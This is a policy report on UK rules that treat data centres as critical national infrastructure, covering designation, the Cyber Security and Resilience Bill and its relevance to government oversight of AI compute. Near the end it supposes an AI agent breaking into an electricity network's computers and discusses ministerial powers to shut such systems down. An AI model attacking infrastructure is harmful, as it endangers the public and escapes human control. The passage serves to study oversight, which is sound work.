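# Data Centres as Critical Infrastructure in the UK, Australia, Japan and Partner States, and What the Rules Offer for Oversight of AI Compute

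## Background: designation, registration, screening and AI compute

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the power, cooling and security they need. Email, banking and hospital records all run in data centres, and so do nearly all large artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In recent years the UK, Australia, Japan, Singapore and Norway have begun to treat these buildings, or the cloud services that run in them, as infrastructure the country depends on, and have passed or proposed rules for them. The rules now in force deal with outages, cyberattacks and hostile ownership. No government wrote them to oversee AI, but each gives a state some knowledge of, or power over, the places where companies train and run AI models.

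That makes them relevant to compute oversight, which is a government's ability to know who holds and uses large amounts of AI compute and to act on that knowledge. AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them.

Legislators usually have more mundane events in mind. The UK Government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, cites a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centres serving one hospital trust failed and most clinical IT systems went down at three hospitals. Rules written after an outage like that will require operators to plan for failures and report them. Countries differ a good deal in whether such rules also give the government any information about a hall full of AI chips.

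### Who owns the building and who owns the machines

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) defines a data centre as a physical structure with an area for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, plus the infrastructure that supports the equipment: electricity supply, control of temperature, dust, humidity and fire, and systems for security and resilience. A group of buildings or part of a single building can qualify. The definition is based on the structure, although the computers inside often belong to someone else.

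Companies once kept their servers in their own offices. According to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Clark, 2025), many later moved the equipment to dedicated buildings, and specialist firms began renting out space in such buildings in the 1990s and 2000s. Four parties can now have a stake in one site. A landlord owns the land and the building. An operator runs the power, cooling and security, and is often the landlord too. A cloud provider owns machines and sells their computing power over the internet. A customer runs software on the provider's machines, or on its own machines installed in the operator's hall. One company can fill all four roles, or they can be split among as many as four companies in different countries.

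In an enterprise data centre, one organisation owns and operates the facility only for its own use. In a colocation data centre, the operator supplies the building, power, cooling and connections, and customers rent space for their own equipment. Clark adds a third type, co-hosting, where the operator also owns the computers and sells storage and processing as a service.

"Hyperscale" describes a data centre's size, and "AI" means that it runs hardware specialised for AI. Neither term describes ownership, so a campus can be a hyperscale site, an AI site and a colocation site at once. Hyperscale sites can draw more than 100 megawatts (MW), and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among their main builders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest AI data centres, counts nearby buildings as a single site if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator.

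"Enterprise" has two senses. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, classes about 60% of data centres as enterprise and 40% as colocation, but its enterprise category includes buildings in which a cloud company owns everything and rents the computing power to outsiders. The UK Bill's definition is narrower, because the data centre's sole purpose must be to provide IT services for the undertaking that owns or manages it. On a plain reading, a cloud company's building does not meet that definition. An AI developer's own building is harder to classify if the developer trains models there and then sells access to them.

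### From megawatts to chips

Operators hardly ever publish the computing performance of their hardware, so the industry and its regulators measure data centres by electrical power. The measure in the UK Bill is rated IT load, the maximum electrical power available to the computing equipment in the building. (The government's policy paper describes it more loosely, as the supply to installed equipment in normal operation, which would give a lower figure for a half-empty hall.)

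Rated IT load excludes cooling and other overheads. Across the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers, total facility power is 20–50% higher than IT power, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. A newspaper's "100 MW data centre" could refer to rated IT load, total facility power or average consumption.

Dividing a site's power capacity by the power one rack needs gives the number of racks, and so the number of chips, it can run. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, sells a 72-chip rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which is now in full production. NVIDIA gives the rack a design power of 227 kilowatts (kW) at the chips' highest power setting. One megawatt (1,000 kW) is enough for 4.4 racks, which means four whole racks with 288 chips. The table repeats the calculation for larger sites and, for comparison, for the earlier GB200 rack, which also holds 72 chips and which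 NVIDIA (2025) rates at about 120 kW.

| Rated IT load | Vera Rubin racks | Vera Rubin chips | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 4 | 288 | 576 |
| 10 MW | 44 | 3,168 | 5,976 |
| 100 MW | 440 | 31,680 | 59,976 |

The sizes are based on the UK Bill, which would regulate most data centres from 1 MW and enterprise ones from 10 MW, and on the rough threshold for hyperscale, 100 MW.

These counts assume that every watt goes to racks of AI chips running at full power, but real sites hold fewer or more chips than that. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's standard design, fits 1,152 chips into 5 MW, or about 230 chips per megawatt. Its 16 racks draw 3.6 MW in total, which leaves more than a quarter of the power for networking, storage, cooling and other needs. NVIDIA advertises 40,000 chips in a 100 MW site, using software that holds chips below their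 maximum power and moves unused power to racks that need it. A 100 MW site could therefore hold about 23,000 chips or 40,000 of the same model.

The conversion also changes with each generation of hardware. Pilz and Heim made the same calculation in 2023 for the H100, then NVIDIA's leading chip, and got about 16,000 chips in 20 MW, or nearly 800 per megawatt. The number of chips per megawatt has since fallen by more than half, but each chip does far more. NVIDIA projects that Vera Rubin can train one type of large model with a quarter of the chips that GB200 needs. If that holds, a megawatt of Vera Rubin racks does about twice the training work of a megawatt of GB200 racks, so more computing fits under any legal threshold set in megawatts.

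Even among sites running today, electrical power is only a rough guide to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power, while Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, has 824 MW. Yet Abilene, which uses different chips, has more computing power, equal to about 1.02 million H100s compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle.

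Megawatts at least convey scale. *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, Down To Earth's article on an International Energy Agency report, puts a conventional data centre at 10–25 MW. The UK's data centres together have a capacity of about 2,000 MW, according to Clark (2026) in the Commons Library briefing *Data centres*. The largest AI site that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW. The UK government has named five "AI Growth Zones", which could support data centres of more than 500 MW.

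### Why proposals for AI oversight start with compute

People who want governments to oversee AI focus on compute because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, wired together, in very few places. The influential *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make compute practical to govern. It is detectable, because big clusters use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold a physical chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from anyone. Regulators can count it, and only a few companies control key steps in its supply chain. Computing power is also concentrated at large sites. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* appeared, 13 large American sites held about 15% of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, and Epoch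 AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The case for overseeing compute would weaken if developers learned to train models well across many small clusters. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how efficiently they could do this as an open question.

### Five legal tools

Governments have reached for five tools, and the plainest way to tell them apart is by what sets each one off.

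Designation is a government's decision to officially declare a sector or an asset critical. In September 2024 the UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure (CNI), its label for assets and systems whose loss would seriously harm essential services, national security or the working of the state. Eighteen months later, the government acknowledged in a policy paper that data centres still faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience. A designation can change how officials plan for a crisis without changing an operator's legal duties.

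Security duties require an operator to manage risks and report serious incidents. They begin when a facility or its operator meets a legal test, usually of size or importance. The UK Bill would create such duties, but it is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords will consider the latest Commons amendments on 7 December 2026.

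Registration requires those who own or run listed kinds of facilities to give the state details about them. A register's usefulness depends on which details the law requires. Under the UK Bill, operators would have three months to give Ofcom, the communications regulator, a name, an address, contact details and nominated representatives. Ministers could add to these requirements later. The current list would let Ofcom find and contact operators, but it includes no information about chips.

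Licensing goes further than registration because an operator needs permission before it can run a facility. The requirement applies to facilities above a threshold set in law. A regulator can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, which it normally cannot do with a registration. Singapore passed a law of this type in October 2026, and *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence.

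Investment screening lets a government examine an acquisition on national security grounds and block it or set conditions. Screening starts when someone proposes to buy a company, a stake or an asset, so a company that builds a large AI site with its own money and never sells a share of it may never be screened.

One statute can combine several of these mechanisms. The UK Bill contains security duties and a form of registration, and would also let ministers issue directions for national security purposes.

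### Five questions for every regime

A government that wanted to oversee AI compute would need answers to five questions:

1. Which facilities exist, and where?
2. Who owns and controls them?
3. What chips do they hold?
4. Who uses them, and for what?
5. Can the government order something to stop?

Governments have often lacked a list of the data centres in their country. Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2025) reproduces an early 2025 answer from the responsible UK department, which was asked how data centre capacity had grown since 2008. The department replied that it had not collected the figures, and it could offer an estimate only for colocation sites. Outsiders can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images, permits and company statements, and reports that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor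 of 1.4 of the true value. Sites under 100 MW are harder to find with these methods, and a site of that size can hold some 30,000 current chips.

The UK's data centre operators are easy to survey, since ten of them take 80% of the market's revenue and control two-thirds of live capacity, according to the government's policy paper. But the operator controls the power and physical access to the site, while the owner of the machines decides who may use them. Either may answer to a parent company or an investor abroad, so a rule that covers only one of these parties gives a partial picture of control.

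A data centre's operator may not know which chips the building holds, at least in colocation, where customers bring their own equipment. Pilz and Heim warned in 2023 that AI clusters are hard to tell from general-purpose ones without knowing the hardware, because both use similar buildings and servers. An inspector would probably find it easier to tell them apart today, because racks that draw 227 kW and need liquid cooling are more conspicuous. The inspector would still need a legal right to enter and a reason to count the chips.

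Finding out who uses a data centre, and for what, is harder still. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, a large AI site that came into operation in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user, so a government that knew only the owner would identify the wrong AI developer. Cloud customers may also share a site and change from day to day. One proposed remedy is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which would require providers to verify who their customers are and, in some versions, what they use the service for. Learning what a customer is computing is a technical problem as well as a legal one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that owners would have to monitor and report on how their machines are used, which would clearly reduce privacy, and would have to separate AI work from other work. In 2024 it was still an open problem whether signs such as patterns of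 processor activity could reliably distinguish between training a model, running one and doing something unrelated to AI.

The power a government needs to order a stop depends on what it wants to stop. Screening law can halt a sale, and a licensing authority may be able to close a facility. To cut off one customer, or end one training run in a building that otherwise complies with every rule, the government needs a more specific power that binds a company technically able to carry out the order. The operator of a colocation data centre could cut the electricity to a customer's racks, but it would have no ordinary means of ending one job while leaving the customer's other work running.

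## The UK's 2024 designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure

On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, announced that the government had classed data centres as critical national infrastructure. They were the first sector to gain this status since space and defence in 2015. The government's press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, promised a dedicated team of senior officials to monitor and anticipate threats. Operators would get priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and officials would coordinate the emergency services if an incident occurred. For example, if attackers hit a data centre holding critical patient records, the government would step in to make sure that hospitals had contingency plans.

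The status has one other practical benefit, which the press release left out. Grid operators can impose planned power cuts if demand for electricity threatens to exceed supply, and Clark notes that CNI sites are exempt. The data centre industry had wanted this exemption since the 2022 energy crisis, when the government drew up plans for rolling blackouts. The Record's *UK designates the data center sector part of its 'Critical National Infrastructure'* reports that telecoms networks would have kept their power that winter, while the data centres they relied on could have lost theirs. The winter was mild and nobody had to use the plans.

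The announcement was an administrative decision that changed no law. It did not require operators to register, meet a security standard or report incidents, and an operator that ignored it would have faced no penalty. The law firm CMS explained this to its clients in *Data Centres officially designated as "Critical National Infrastructure"* (2024), and Clark's briefing for MPs gives the same account.

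### What counts as CNI, and who decides

*Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023), a consultation paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the official definition of critical national infrastructure (CNI). The definition covers critical facilities, systems and networks, and the workers who run them. Officials weigh the damage that loss or compromise would do to essential services, including economic and social effects and possible deaths, or to national security, defence and the functioning of the state.

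Each CNI sector has a lead department, which works with companies to identify the critical assets, understand the risks and check that someone is reducing them. Officials plot the assets on a secure mapping tool so colleagues with the right clearance can see which services would fail together. Owners can expect more support from the lead department and the security agencies, and more scrutiny.

DSIT leads on data centres, within structures run by the Cabinet Office. In UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), a written statement to both Houses, ministers made data infrastructure a sub-sector of Communications, though news reports tended to treat data centres as a new sector alongside the existing 13. Ministers defined data infrastructure as physical data centres together with cloud infrastructure, and the press release names Microsoft,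 Amazon and Google among the cloud operators covered.

The 2024 designation covers a whole industry, although the definition of critical national infrastructure concerns particular assets. Officials had already designated some individual data centres before 2024, such as ones that handled government or defence data. In 2023 DSIT expected "some parts" of the sector to meet the definition, implying that others would not. The 2024 announcement set no size threshold and listed no sites, so neither operators nor outsiders can tell from it whether officials regard a particular data centre or AI cluster as critical.

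### How the government got there

In its 2020 National Data Strategy, the government promised a stronger framework for managing risks to the infrastructure behind the country's data. It launched a call for views on 26 May 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation on data storage and processing infrastructure security and resilience opened* (2022). In the call, published as *Data storage and processing infrastructure security and resilience* (UK Government, 2022), officials described data centres as "relatively unregulated" for security and resilience. They were concerned about outages, intruders and owners. For example, a new data centre might gather, alter or disrupt data on behalf of a hostile state, a risk that a law on acquisitions could miss. They also asked operators and cloud providers for a breakdown of their customers, though answering was voluntary.

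The call for views was still open on 19 July 2022, when the temperature in London reached 40°C and the data centres at Guy's Hospital and St Thomas' Hospital both failed. Each was supposed to back up the other. According to the trust's own review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), the failures affected 371 IT systems, including patient records, prescribing and test ordering. Staff switched to paper. While the main patient systems were down, the trust carried out 71% of its usual planned surgical admissions and 68% of its diagnostic tests. Full recovery took weeks, and the trust spent an unbudgeted £1.4 million on technology, excluding the cost of the lost treatment. By January 2023 reviewers had found one case of moderate harm to a patient and none of serious harm.

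The review attributed the failure to a combination of poor cooling, old equipment, responsibility for the data centres shared among too many people, and too little action by staff on the day to bring the temperature down. It called the failure potentially preventable, because the trust might have predicted that a heatwave could take down both data centres at once.

Ministers have cited this case ever since, but the proposals that DSIT put out for consultation in December 2023 would probably not have applied to either hospital site, even if Parliament had enacted them before the heatwave. The consultation concentrated on data centres that serve outside customers, as had the government's earlier questions about data centre security, whereas the trust's data centres were part of its own estate.

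In that consultation, DSIT nonetheless made a serious attempt at regulation, proposing a register, security duties, incident reporting and a regulator. The security agencies had examined a sample of data centres, partly through voluntary audits, and had found generally high standards with some gaps and inconsistencies. DSIT argued for going further on the economic grounds that operators protect their sites to the level their customers demand and have little reason to pay for protection against losses that fall on others. If a heatwave or a coordinated attack took down several sites at once, the harm to the country could far exceed the harm to any one company. The trade association techUK rejected this argument, replying that existing regulation and commercial contracts already dealt with the risks adequately.

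CNI status was a side question in the 2023 paper. DSIT asked for comments on it and stressed that it had not decided.

Labour won the general election in July 2024. That month, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Kyle said when he announced the designation that the failure had disrupted appointment and record systems at 60% of GP practices. In *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, McCarron cites an estimate of £7.8 billion in damage. McCarron also cites a ransomware attack that year on Synnovis, a pathology firm, which led hospitals including Guy's and St Thomas' to cancel operations.

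McCarron expects CNI status to reduce the impact of incidents like these, but that seems doubtful. A bad update can crash a machine however well defended the building is, and the Synnovis attack was on a supplier. Both incidents show how much the health service depends on computers, which is a reason to take digital infrastructure seriously, but neither would have gone differently if data centres had already been designated as CNI.

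### A sector the government could only estimate

The written statement listed better "visibility" of the industry as one purpose of the designation. No operator had to register, so in 2023 DSIT could only estimate that about 170 colocation operators had at least 250 sites between them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Data centres as critical national infrastructure* (2024) used a figure of 500 data centres in September 2024, and techUK put the total at 450 that November. These numbers do not all count the same thing, and nobody could say which was closest. Clark attributes this to the UK having no formal definition of a data centre, no register, and no industrial classification code, which statisticians use to count the firms in an industry and measure their output. The UK still had no such code in November 2026.

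Estimates of capacity are a little more reliable. In May 2025 DSIT estimated colocation capacity in Great Britain at about 1.6 gigawatts (GW) of rated IT load for 2024. Two-thirds, or 1,048 MW, was in London, with 154 MW in Wales and 128 MW in the South East. The London figure matches the property firm JLL's figure for the third quarter of 2024 exactly, so the official estimate probably relies at least partly on commercial market data. The more recent UK total of about 2 GW may have different coverage, so the difference between the two totals is a poor measure of growth.

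The 2024 estimate covers only colocation, which is its main weakness for assessing AI compute. It omits data centres that companies build for themselves, including those that cloud companies own and fill with their own machines. techUK has also said that nobody knows how resilient enterprise sites are. These gaps will matter more as sites grow. Developers have proposed a 1 GW campus near Elsham in Lincolnshire, which would almost match London's total colocation capacity in 2024, and the government thinks the country will need around 6 GW by 2030.

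### The status in planning decisions

Kyle presented the designation partly as a way to attract investors, and on the same day he welcomed a £3.75 billion plan for a data centre in Hertfordshire. One might expect the new status to affect planning permission, since local councils had been rejecting large data centres on green belt land, the protected countryside around towns. The government then approved three in seven months, according to Jones Day's *Data Centres One of the Winners as the English Planning System Adapts* (2025). When it approved the first, at Court Lane in Iver, in December 2024, the BBC's *Rejected data centre gets approval after appeal* mentioned the CNI designation.

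The decision letters give other reasons. For Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (2025) relied on a "clear and pressing need" for capacity, a shortage of alternative sites and the risk that investment would go abroad. It also found support in the National Planning Policy Framework, England's planning rulebook, which the government revised in December 2024 to tell councils to identify suitable locations for data centres.

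The third case, Woodlands Park in Iver, is the most telling because an earlier government had rejected a larger data centre on the same former landfill site in October 2023. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government approved a smaller one in July 2025, in a letter that does not mention CNI status. Between the two decisions, the estimated need around Slough had risen, and the revised framework had introduced the "grey belt", a category for green belt land that contributes less to the purposes of the green belt. The planning inspector recommended approval but thought the site was too valuable to the green belt to count as grey belt. The minister overruled him on that point and so gave no weight to green belt harm.

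The status also did not protect the approval of a data centre in Iver, which the council had refused twice. Environmental groups challenged the approval in court, and the government conceded. According to Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review*, the government accepted that there had been a "serious logical error" in the process for deciding whether the scheme needed an environmental impact assessment.

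A Greater London Authority planning document cites CNI recognition as policy context but conflates it with the requirement for local plans to allocate sites, which comes from the planning framework. CNI status is also easily confused with the separate regime for "nationally significant infrastructure projects", in which a minister decides on an application in place of the local council. As Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data centres now nationally significant infrastructure projects* (2026) explains, regulations made on 8 January 2026 opened that route to data centres. A developer has to ask to use it, and the minister has to agree that the particular project is of national significance, which membership of a CNI sector does not guarantee.

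Since then the government has continued to make data centres easier to build. Councils in England must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for them, Clark reports. In October 2026, as local opposition grew, ministers published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant. It offers "strategic" projects help with faster grid connections if they meet tests on matters such as environmental standards and skills. Developers badly want these connections, so a government could attach conditions about AI chips to such an offer, though the conditions Clark describes concern benefits to local communities.

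### Symbol or groundwork

Many observers thought the designation was mostly symbolic. Industry representatives told The Record that it was more a statement of intent than an immediate change. Mishcon de Reya welcomed it but said it codified what most people already assumed, and called the claim about protection from cyberattacks "somewhat optimistic". The government had said that CNI status would deter criminals, but did not answer when The Record asked how.

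One argument for the designation is that it prepared the way for legislation. DSIT had written in 2023 that a CNI designation might lead to a security framework for the sector where existing rules were inadequate, and some lawyers correctly read the September 2024 announcement as a sign that regulation was coming. In April 2025 the government proposed to bring data centres into what became the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In its March 2026 policy paper, it used the designation to support this change, arguing that data centres had the same standing as water and energy but were subject to no minimum requirements.

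The sequence of events only partly supports this view. Officials had proposed a register and legal duties in December 2023, nine months before the designation, and the new government had announced the Bill in July 2024. Ministers could have added data centres to the Bill without first designating them as CNI. The designation probably made the addition easier to defend, particularly against an industry that had said it needed no new rules. But the Bill's duties would depend on a data centre's capacity in megawatts, whether or not officials had designated it as critical.

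### What the status offers for compute oversight

The designation gives officials a reason to ask which data centres exist and where, and a map on which to record the answers, but it does not oblige anyone to answer. Planning files often contain more information about new buildings. For example, the Woodlands Park letter gives the location, the number of buildings and the maximum floor area, as well as the power of the rejected scheme (147 MW).

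CNI status does not require disclosure of owners. In December 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the government regarded large-scale AI and data centre infrastructure as strategically important, and what ownership safeguards it would apply. The minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026), mentioned the CNI designation and the Bill, but the only power over ownership that the minister cited came from investment screening law.

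Designating data centres as CNI does not give officials information about the chips inside them, and the definition gives officials little reason to seek it. They judge an asset by the harm that would follow from its loss or compromise. A small server hall that runs a payment system could therefore rank above a huge cluster that trains AI models, because a week-long outage at the cluster would not disrupt hospitals or banks. The cluster could still qualify under the national security part of the definition, for instance if a foreign state might steal a valuable model from it. The definition does not address danger from what the owner does with the machines.

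Officials have taken more interest in customers. They asked for them directly in the 2022 call for views, and by 2023 DSIT was working with the Cabinet Office and industry to trace critical dependencies. That work should help identify a hospital or a telecoms network that relies on a given site. It is much less likely to identify an AI developer that rents thousands of chips there, unless an essential service depends on that developer.

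The designation gives the government no legal power to halt a data centre's operations. Its practical benefits all help to keep data centres running. For example, the exemption from planned power cuts means that an AI cluster with CNI status could stay on during an electricity shortage while nearby homes lost power. In an emergency involving AI, the dedicated team might know whom to contact at the operator, but it would have to ask for cooperation or find a legal power elsewhere.

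## The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: legal duties for data centres

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would place legal duties on data centres, which CNI status did not. It would amend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which require operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to protect their computer systems. Ministers introduced the Bill in November 2025, but Parliament had not passed it by early December 2026, so no data centre yet has a duty under it.

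### How a data centre becomes an essential service

The NIS Regulations list essential services, most with a size threshold. An organisation that provides a listed service above the threshold becomes an operator of an essential service and must secure its systems and report incidents. The Bill would add "data centre service" to the list.

Under the Bill text that the UK Parliament published in November 2025, an operator would be in scope if its UK site meets the Bill's definition of a data centre and has a rated IT load of 1 MW or more. The threshold would be 10 MW if the operator provides the data centre on an "enterprise basis".

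The law automatically treats an operator as designated from the first day it meets the threshold, even if the company is based abroad. The regulator can also designate an operator individually by serving a notice. The 2018 Regulations provide this route for organisations that fall below a threshold but whose failure would cause serious disruption.

The threshold applies to each data centre, so a company with ten scattered 900 kW sites would not be automatically designated. Ten such buildings on one campus might be, because the Bill allows a group of structures to count as one data centre, though it does not specify how close together they must be. Gowling WLG reads the definition as excluding smaller server rooms and facilities that were not purpose-built. The Bill's wording is less clear, since it covers part of a building and does not mention purpose-built facilities. A modest room could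 hold five current AI racks, which together would exceed 1 MW.

The Bill also covers government data centres, except those run by the intelligence agencies. It exempts commercial services for the government to the extent that they handle material classified as secret or top secret.

The hospital failures of July 2022 would probably fall outside these rules, as they would have under the 2023 proposals, because the two hospital server halls are very unlikely to have reached 10 MW each. Hospitals have duties under the health part of the 2018 Regulations, but those duties already existed in 2022 and did not prevent the failures.

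### Cloud companies' halls and private AI clusters

The "sole purpose" test determines which of the two thresholds applies. A data centre counts as an enterprise data centre only if it serves no undertaking other than the one that owns or manages it.

A cloud company's own data hall fails this test on a plain reading, so the 1 MW threshold would apply. The company could argue that its undertaking is renting out computers, and that the hall serves only that undertaking. But a colocation operator could make the same argument about renting out space, and accepting it would leave hardly any data centres in the 1 MW category.

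An AI developer that builds a cluster and uses it only to train its own models is running an enterprise data centre. Selling access to the finished models probably does not change that. A bank's data centre that runs online banking for customers still serves the bank's own business, and a chatbot running on its developer's own machines looks similar. The developer would lose enterprise status if it let outsiders run their own software on the cluster, even on spare chips, because serving the developer's own business must be the data centre's "sole purpose". The Bill's definition does not mention AI, so Ofcom or a court could interpret it differently.

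The classification makes little difference for the largest clusters, because every data centre of 10 MW or more is in scope regardless. It matters only for sites between 1 MW and 10 MW, each of which can power at most a few thousand current chips.

The duties fall on the provider of the physical structure. If a developer rented space for 500 MW of chips from a colocation company, the colocation company would be the operator of an essential service, rather than the developer, even if the developer owned every chip inside.

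Cloud providers, except small firms, would have a second set of duties for the service they sell. The 2018 Regulations already cover cloud computing, and the Bill redefines it as remote access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with demand and that customers can obtain for themselves when they want. A company that rents computing power by the hour clearly meets this definition. One that leases an entire cluster to a single AI developer for five years may not, because the customer isn't sharing the resources. It is also unclear whether a company that sells access to a language model provides a cloud service. Two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the regulated digital services to draw out the government's view, as UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records.

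### What operators would have to do

Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology and Ofcom would jointly regulate data centres. The government's policy paper calls Ofcom the operational regulator, so operators would deal with Ofcom day to day. The Secretary of State's department, DSIT, was still in charge when the Bill reached the House of Lords in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's list of Bill documents. The Information Commission, the data protection regulator, would oversee cloud providers. A cloud company with its own data centres would therefore answer to Ofcom for the buildings and to the Information Commission for the service.

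An operator must register its name, contact details and the names of its directors or partners within three months of designation, and report any change within seven days. A company gives the address of its registered or principal office. The Bill's list of required details does not include the data centre's address, the number of sites the company runs or their capacity, although regulators will need to know the capacity to tell whether an operator is in scope.

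Operators have a broad duty to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the network and information systems their service relies on, and to prevent incidents or limit their impact. For a colocation company, these are mainly the systems that run the building, such as cooling controls and door access, and would not ordinarily include customers' own servers. The company can therefore comply fully even if a tenant stores a valuable AI model on a badly configured server that makes the model easy to steal over the internet.

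Ministers can add detail through regulations and a code of practice. Breaking the code would not in itself be an offence, but regulators and courts would have to take it into account.

The incident reporting duties are more specific. An operator must send the regulator an initial notice with brief details within 24 hours of first becoming aware of a significant incident. It must send a full notification within 72 hours of first becoming aware, covering the incident's timing, nature and impact as far as it knows them. It must copy both to the national incident response team, which is part of the NCSC.

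Data centre operators must report a wider range of incidents than most essential services. They must report near misses, because the test includes incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, and threats to the continuity of the service that do not involve a computer fault. If the main cooling failed on a hot day and the backup started just in time, the operator might have to report it. The government plans to define "significant" in later regulations. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing near misses from the duty, while Baroness Harding wanted to add a final report on the cause, normally within a month of the full notification.

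The government would learn from these reports when an AI cluster loses power or cooling. It would learn less about incidents inside the machines, because the operator's duty to report begins only when it becomes aware of an incident, and a colocation company may never find out that someone has copied a model from a tenant's server. A cloud provider would have its own duty to report a serious breach of its service to the Information Commission, but a developer that runs its own machines in a rented hall might have no duty to report to either regulator.

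After sending the full notification, the operator must take reasonable steps to work out which of its UK customers the incident is likely to harm, then tell them what happened and why it expects them to be affected. Business Quarter describes this as a communications problem because genuine warnings can resemble fraudulent ones. The duty is relevant to compute oversight because an operator needs records of who its customers are in order to warn them. The operator does not have to give the regulator a list of these customers or identify affected customers abroad.

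The bill sets two levels of maximum fine. A company that fails to register or keep its details up to date could be fined up to £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The maximum rises to £17 million or 4% for breaching the security duties, failing to report an incident or ignoring a demand for information. Because 4% of turnover exceeds £17 million once turnover passes £425 million, the large cloud companies would face far higher maximum fines than a small colocation firm. Regulators could also recover their costs from the companies they oversee.

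### National security directions

Part 4 of the Bill contains a much stronger power, which would let the Secretary of State order a regulated organisation to do, or stop doing, a particular thing. The order could go to an operator of an essential service, a regulated cloud provider, or a managed service provider (a firm that runs IT systems for others). It could also go to a "critical supplier", a company that regulators have designated because a failure in its supply to a regulated organisation could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life.

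Under the Bill as introduced, a direction can be given only if a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security, and the direction is necessary and proportionate. "Compromise" covers anything that harms a system's security, availability or reliability, as well as unauthorised access and anything that enables it. A system is relevant if an essential, cloud or managed service relies on it, or if a compromise of either it or a system that such a service relies on would put the other at greater risk.

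A direction could require an operator to hand over information, remove or disable equipment, change a service, or stop using or installing particular goods. It could apply to actions abroad, and it would override a conflicting regulatory duty once the minister had notified the operator of the conflict.

The safeguards depend heavily on the minister's judgement. The minister must give reasons, allow a reasonable time for any action and consult the recipient where practicable, but can skip the reasons and the consultation on national security grounds. The minister can also forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists. The Bill provides for the minister to lay directions before Parliament and to review them, and the government must report on its use of the powers at least every five years. The Bill does not require a judge to approve a direction in advance.

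Inspectors could enter premises to check compliance, examine or remove equipment and test security. Disobeying a direction could lead to a fine of £17 million, or 10% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, once ministers have made regulations on how to calculate turnover. Further fines could reach £100,000 a day. The government could also seek an injunction, which may matter more than a fine to a company training a model worth billions.

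### Could a direction stop an AI workload?

If a hostile state broke into a UK cluster and began copying an AI model with military uses, for example, the minister could order the data centre operator or cloud provider to disconnect the affected machines. The intrusion would be a compromise, and it would plainly put national security at risk.

The power probably also covers an AI system that attacks others. If an AI agent running in a UK data centre were breaking into an electricity network's computers, the minister could order the company hosting the agent to shut it down, because the network's systems are relevant systems under the Bill and the direction need not go to the victim. The Bill does not distinguish between attacks by people and attacks by software, so it would not matter whether anyone had told the agent to attack.

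The power is harder to use against a training run that worries the government for other reasons. If a developer is training a model that might help people make biological weapons, and every computer involved is working as its owner intends, no relevant system has been compromised. The minister might argue that a model with strong hacking abilities is itself a "threat" of compromise. That reading is possible, but it stretches a power designed to deal with cyberattacks, and a developer would have good grounds to challenge it in court.

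Another difficulty is that an AI developer renting space may not be a regulated organisation, so the direction would have to go to its colocation company or cloud provider. A cloud provider can suspend one customer's account, but a colocation company can only take the blunter step of cutting power to the customer's racks.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power designed for AI in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and one independent. The amendment would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Data centres used for AI would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Failing to meet these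 requirements would have been a crime.

These preparations are the proposal's main advantage over Part 4, because an order to shut down a large cluster is of little use if nobody on site knows how to carry it out quickly or whether it is genuine.

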